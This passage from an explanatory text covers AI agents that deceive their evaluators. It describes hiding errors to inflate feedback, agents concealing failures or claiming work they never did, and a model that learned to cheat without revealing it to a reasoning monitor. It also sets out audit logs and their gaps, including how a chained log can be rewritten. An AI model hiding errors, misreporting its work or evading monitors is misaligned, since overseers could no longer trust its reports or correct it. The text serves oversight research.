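| Try, and hide any error | −1 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 1.25 |

Training on this user's feedback would teach the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which behaviour scores better because the user overestimates it more. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to keep the user from underestimating it. For example, it may produce a long log the user doesn't want, because the user would otherwise doubt that it had done the work.

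A theorem covers the case where what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, without random noise. In that case, behaviour that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best must show at least one of these faults when compared with truly optimal behaviour that doesn't look best. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such behaviour in practice.

Designers can try to correct the feedback for what the evaluator couldn't see. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small tests, while ordinary training did so in none. But the correction requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, and sometimes even perfect knowledge of them isn't enough to determine the true values.

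Later work found that agents do misreport. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 language-model agents on tasks they couldn't complete as asked. It reports that every agent sometimes concealed failures or claimed to have done things it had not, although nobody had told it to deceive. These tests don't establish that training on partial observations caused the misreporting.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tried to remove the reward for deception by training an agent together with a monitor that reads the whole trace and makes claims about it. A separate verifier gives the monitor a reward of $+c$ for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and $-c$ for a wrong claim. The agent loses reward when the verifier confirms deception.

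The monitor provably still does best by reporting correctly if the verifier's average scores are off by less than $c/2$. The scores of right and wrong claims differ by at least $c$, so errors this small can't reverse their order. If the agent's penalty also outweighs what it gains by deceiving, honest behaviour is its best choice. In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception more than the alternatives did, and it still helped when the monitor was less capable than the agent. A larger model might find deceptions that such a monitor can't recognise, and even a perfect monitor can't expose a lie if the trace contains no evidence of it.

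### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

An assistant may have reasons to withhold information even when it shares the human's goals, as in one of Garber and colleagues' games. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) define interference as picking an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects on the world. They found several situations in which the best assistant interferes.

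An AI assistant may know something it can't say directly. In one example, a human asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant knows which will work. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. An assistant may also change the options a human sees in order to learn the human's preferences from their choice.

An assistant may also withhold detail because people make mistakes. Suppose a human must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. As in the off-switch game with $\beta = 1$, the human picks the better of two options that differ by $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. A short summary identifies the better setting without giving its exact value, so the human treats the difference as 4 and gets 3.93 on average. A full manual gives the exact value, so the human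 makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1 and gets 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore does slightly better by showing the summary.

The assistant here gains only from real results, unlike the one in Lang and colleagues' model. In a similar software task, the best assistant therefore switches error logging on, because the human needs to know whether the installation worked. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that can freely tell the human everything it knows never has to interfere, if the human responds in the best way. In practice, messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

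An overseer who finds that an agent has removed information therefore can't conclude that the agent meant harm or assume that the removal was helpful. A separate record of the original list would let the overseer check.

### What different records can establish

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs an agent's tools signs a receipt for every call. A checker can compare the agent's report with these receipts to find calls that the agent made up or left out. Each receipt also includes facts from the result, so the checker can detect that an agent claimed five search results when the tool returned three.

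A signed log can also reveal later changes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The hash of entry $k$ covers the previous hash, the entry's number and its content $r_k$:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, k, r_k).$$

Anyone who edits or deletes an entry breaks the log's hash chain unless they also recalculate every later hash. According to *aiAuthZ*, someone with enough access could rewrite the whole log this way, and only a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would reveal it. The system can also make old private data unreadable without breaking the chain, because its hashes cover fingerprints of the data instead of the encrypted data. This eases the conflict between privacy and keeping records for later investigations.

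A log can be intact but incomplete. The recorder described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all, and the paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that protecting a record doesn't by itself prove that the record is true or that anyone authorised the action it describes.

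*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of how to test a log for gaps. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its policy requires each approval to name the recipient and the attachment and to be recorded on a separate server. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway's log confirms delivery, but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the logs cover every email and that each email was approved. If an essential record is missing, the auditor can neither confirm nor disprove the claim.

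The agent doesn't write the gateway's log, so the auditor can check the agent's log against it. A delivery missing from the agent's log is an omission, and an email that appears only in the agent's log may be made up. This check works only if every email has to pass through the gateway.

Records of actions don't show whether the agent understood what it saw. If A opens a file of salaries and reports it as harmless, every log entry can still be accurate. A reviewer can find the mistake by spot-checking A's reports against the files. If a reviewer checks 300 random files and finds no errors, A's error rate is probably below 1%, because an agent with an error rate of 1% would pass such a check only about 5% of the time. But only about 30 of those files would be private, so the check would show only that A probably misses fewer than about 10% of private files. The reviewer would need to check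 about 3,000 random files to bring that figure down to 1%.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | How the agent interpreted what it saw | Anything the agent misread, left out or made up |
| Receipts for tool calls | Invented or omitted calls | Actions outside the recorded tools, and false data from a tool |
| Signed and chained log | Later changes to entries | Events that never reached the log, and entries that were false from the start |
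| Separate record at a gateway | Actions missing from the agent's log | Anything that bypasses the gateway |
| Spot check against the original | Mistakes in the agent's judgement | Rare errors, and lies about cases outside the sample |

### Does monitoring change what agents write?

If a monitor's verdicts affect training, the monitor becomes one of the evaluators in Lang and colleagues' model. Training can then favour traces that look good to the monitor, whether or not the behaviour has improved. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't have this effect, unless they later use its alerts to train the agent.

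Li and colleagues argue that stronger agents can easily get around a fixed monitor. In an OpenAI experiment they cite (Baker and colleagues, 2025), researchers penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, the agents that falsified their transcripts also did so mainly to deceive an automated scorer.

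However, those same agents left their reasoning unaltered. Training against a monitor also reduced deception in Li and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their monitor kept learning along with the agent and checked claims against the whole trace. But measured deception can also fall because some of it has become harder to detect, and small models may be less able to hide deception than large ones.

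A log can be protected from changes and still contain false information. Zhang and colleagues, who built an auditing system in which agents can't change what the platform has recorded, note that a compromised agent may still write misleading reasoning. An overseer can compare that reasoning with records of the agent's actions and their results. If an agent writes that a file is harmless and then sends it to a public address, the transfer record and the file itself are better evidence than the agent's explanation.
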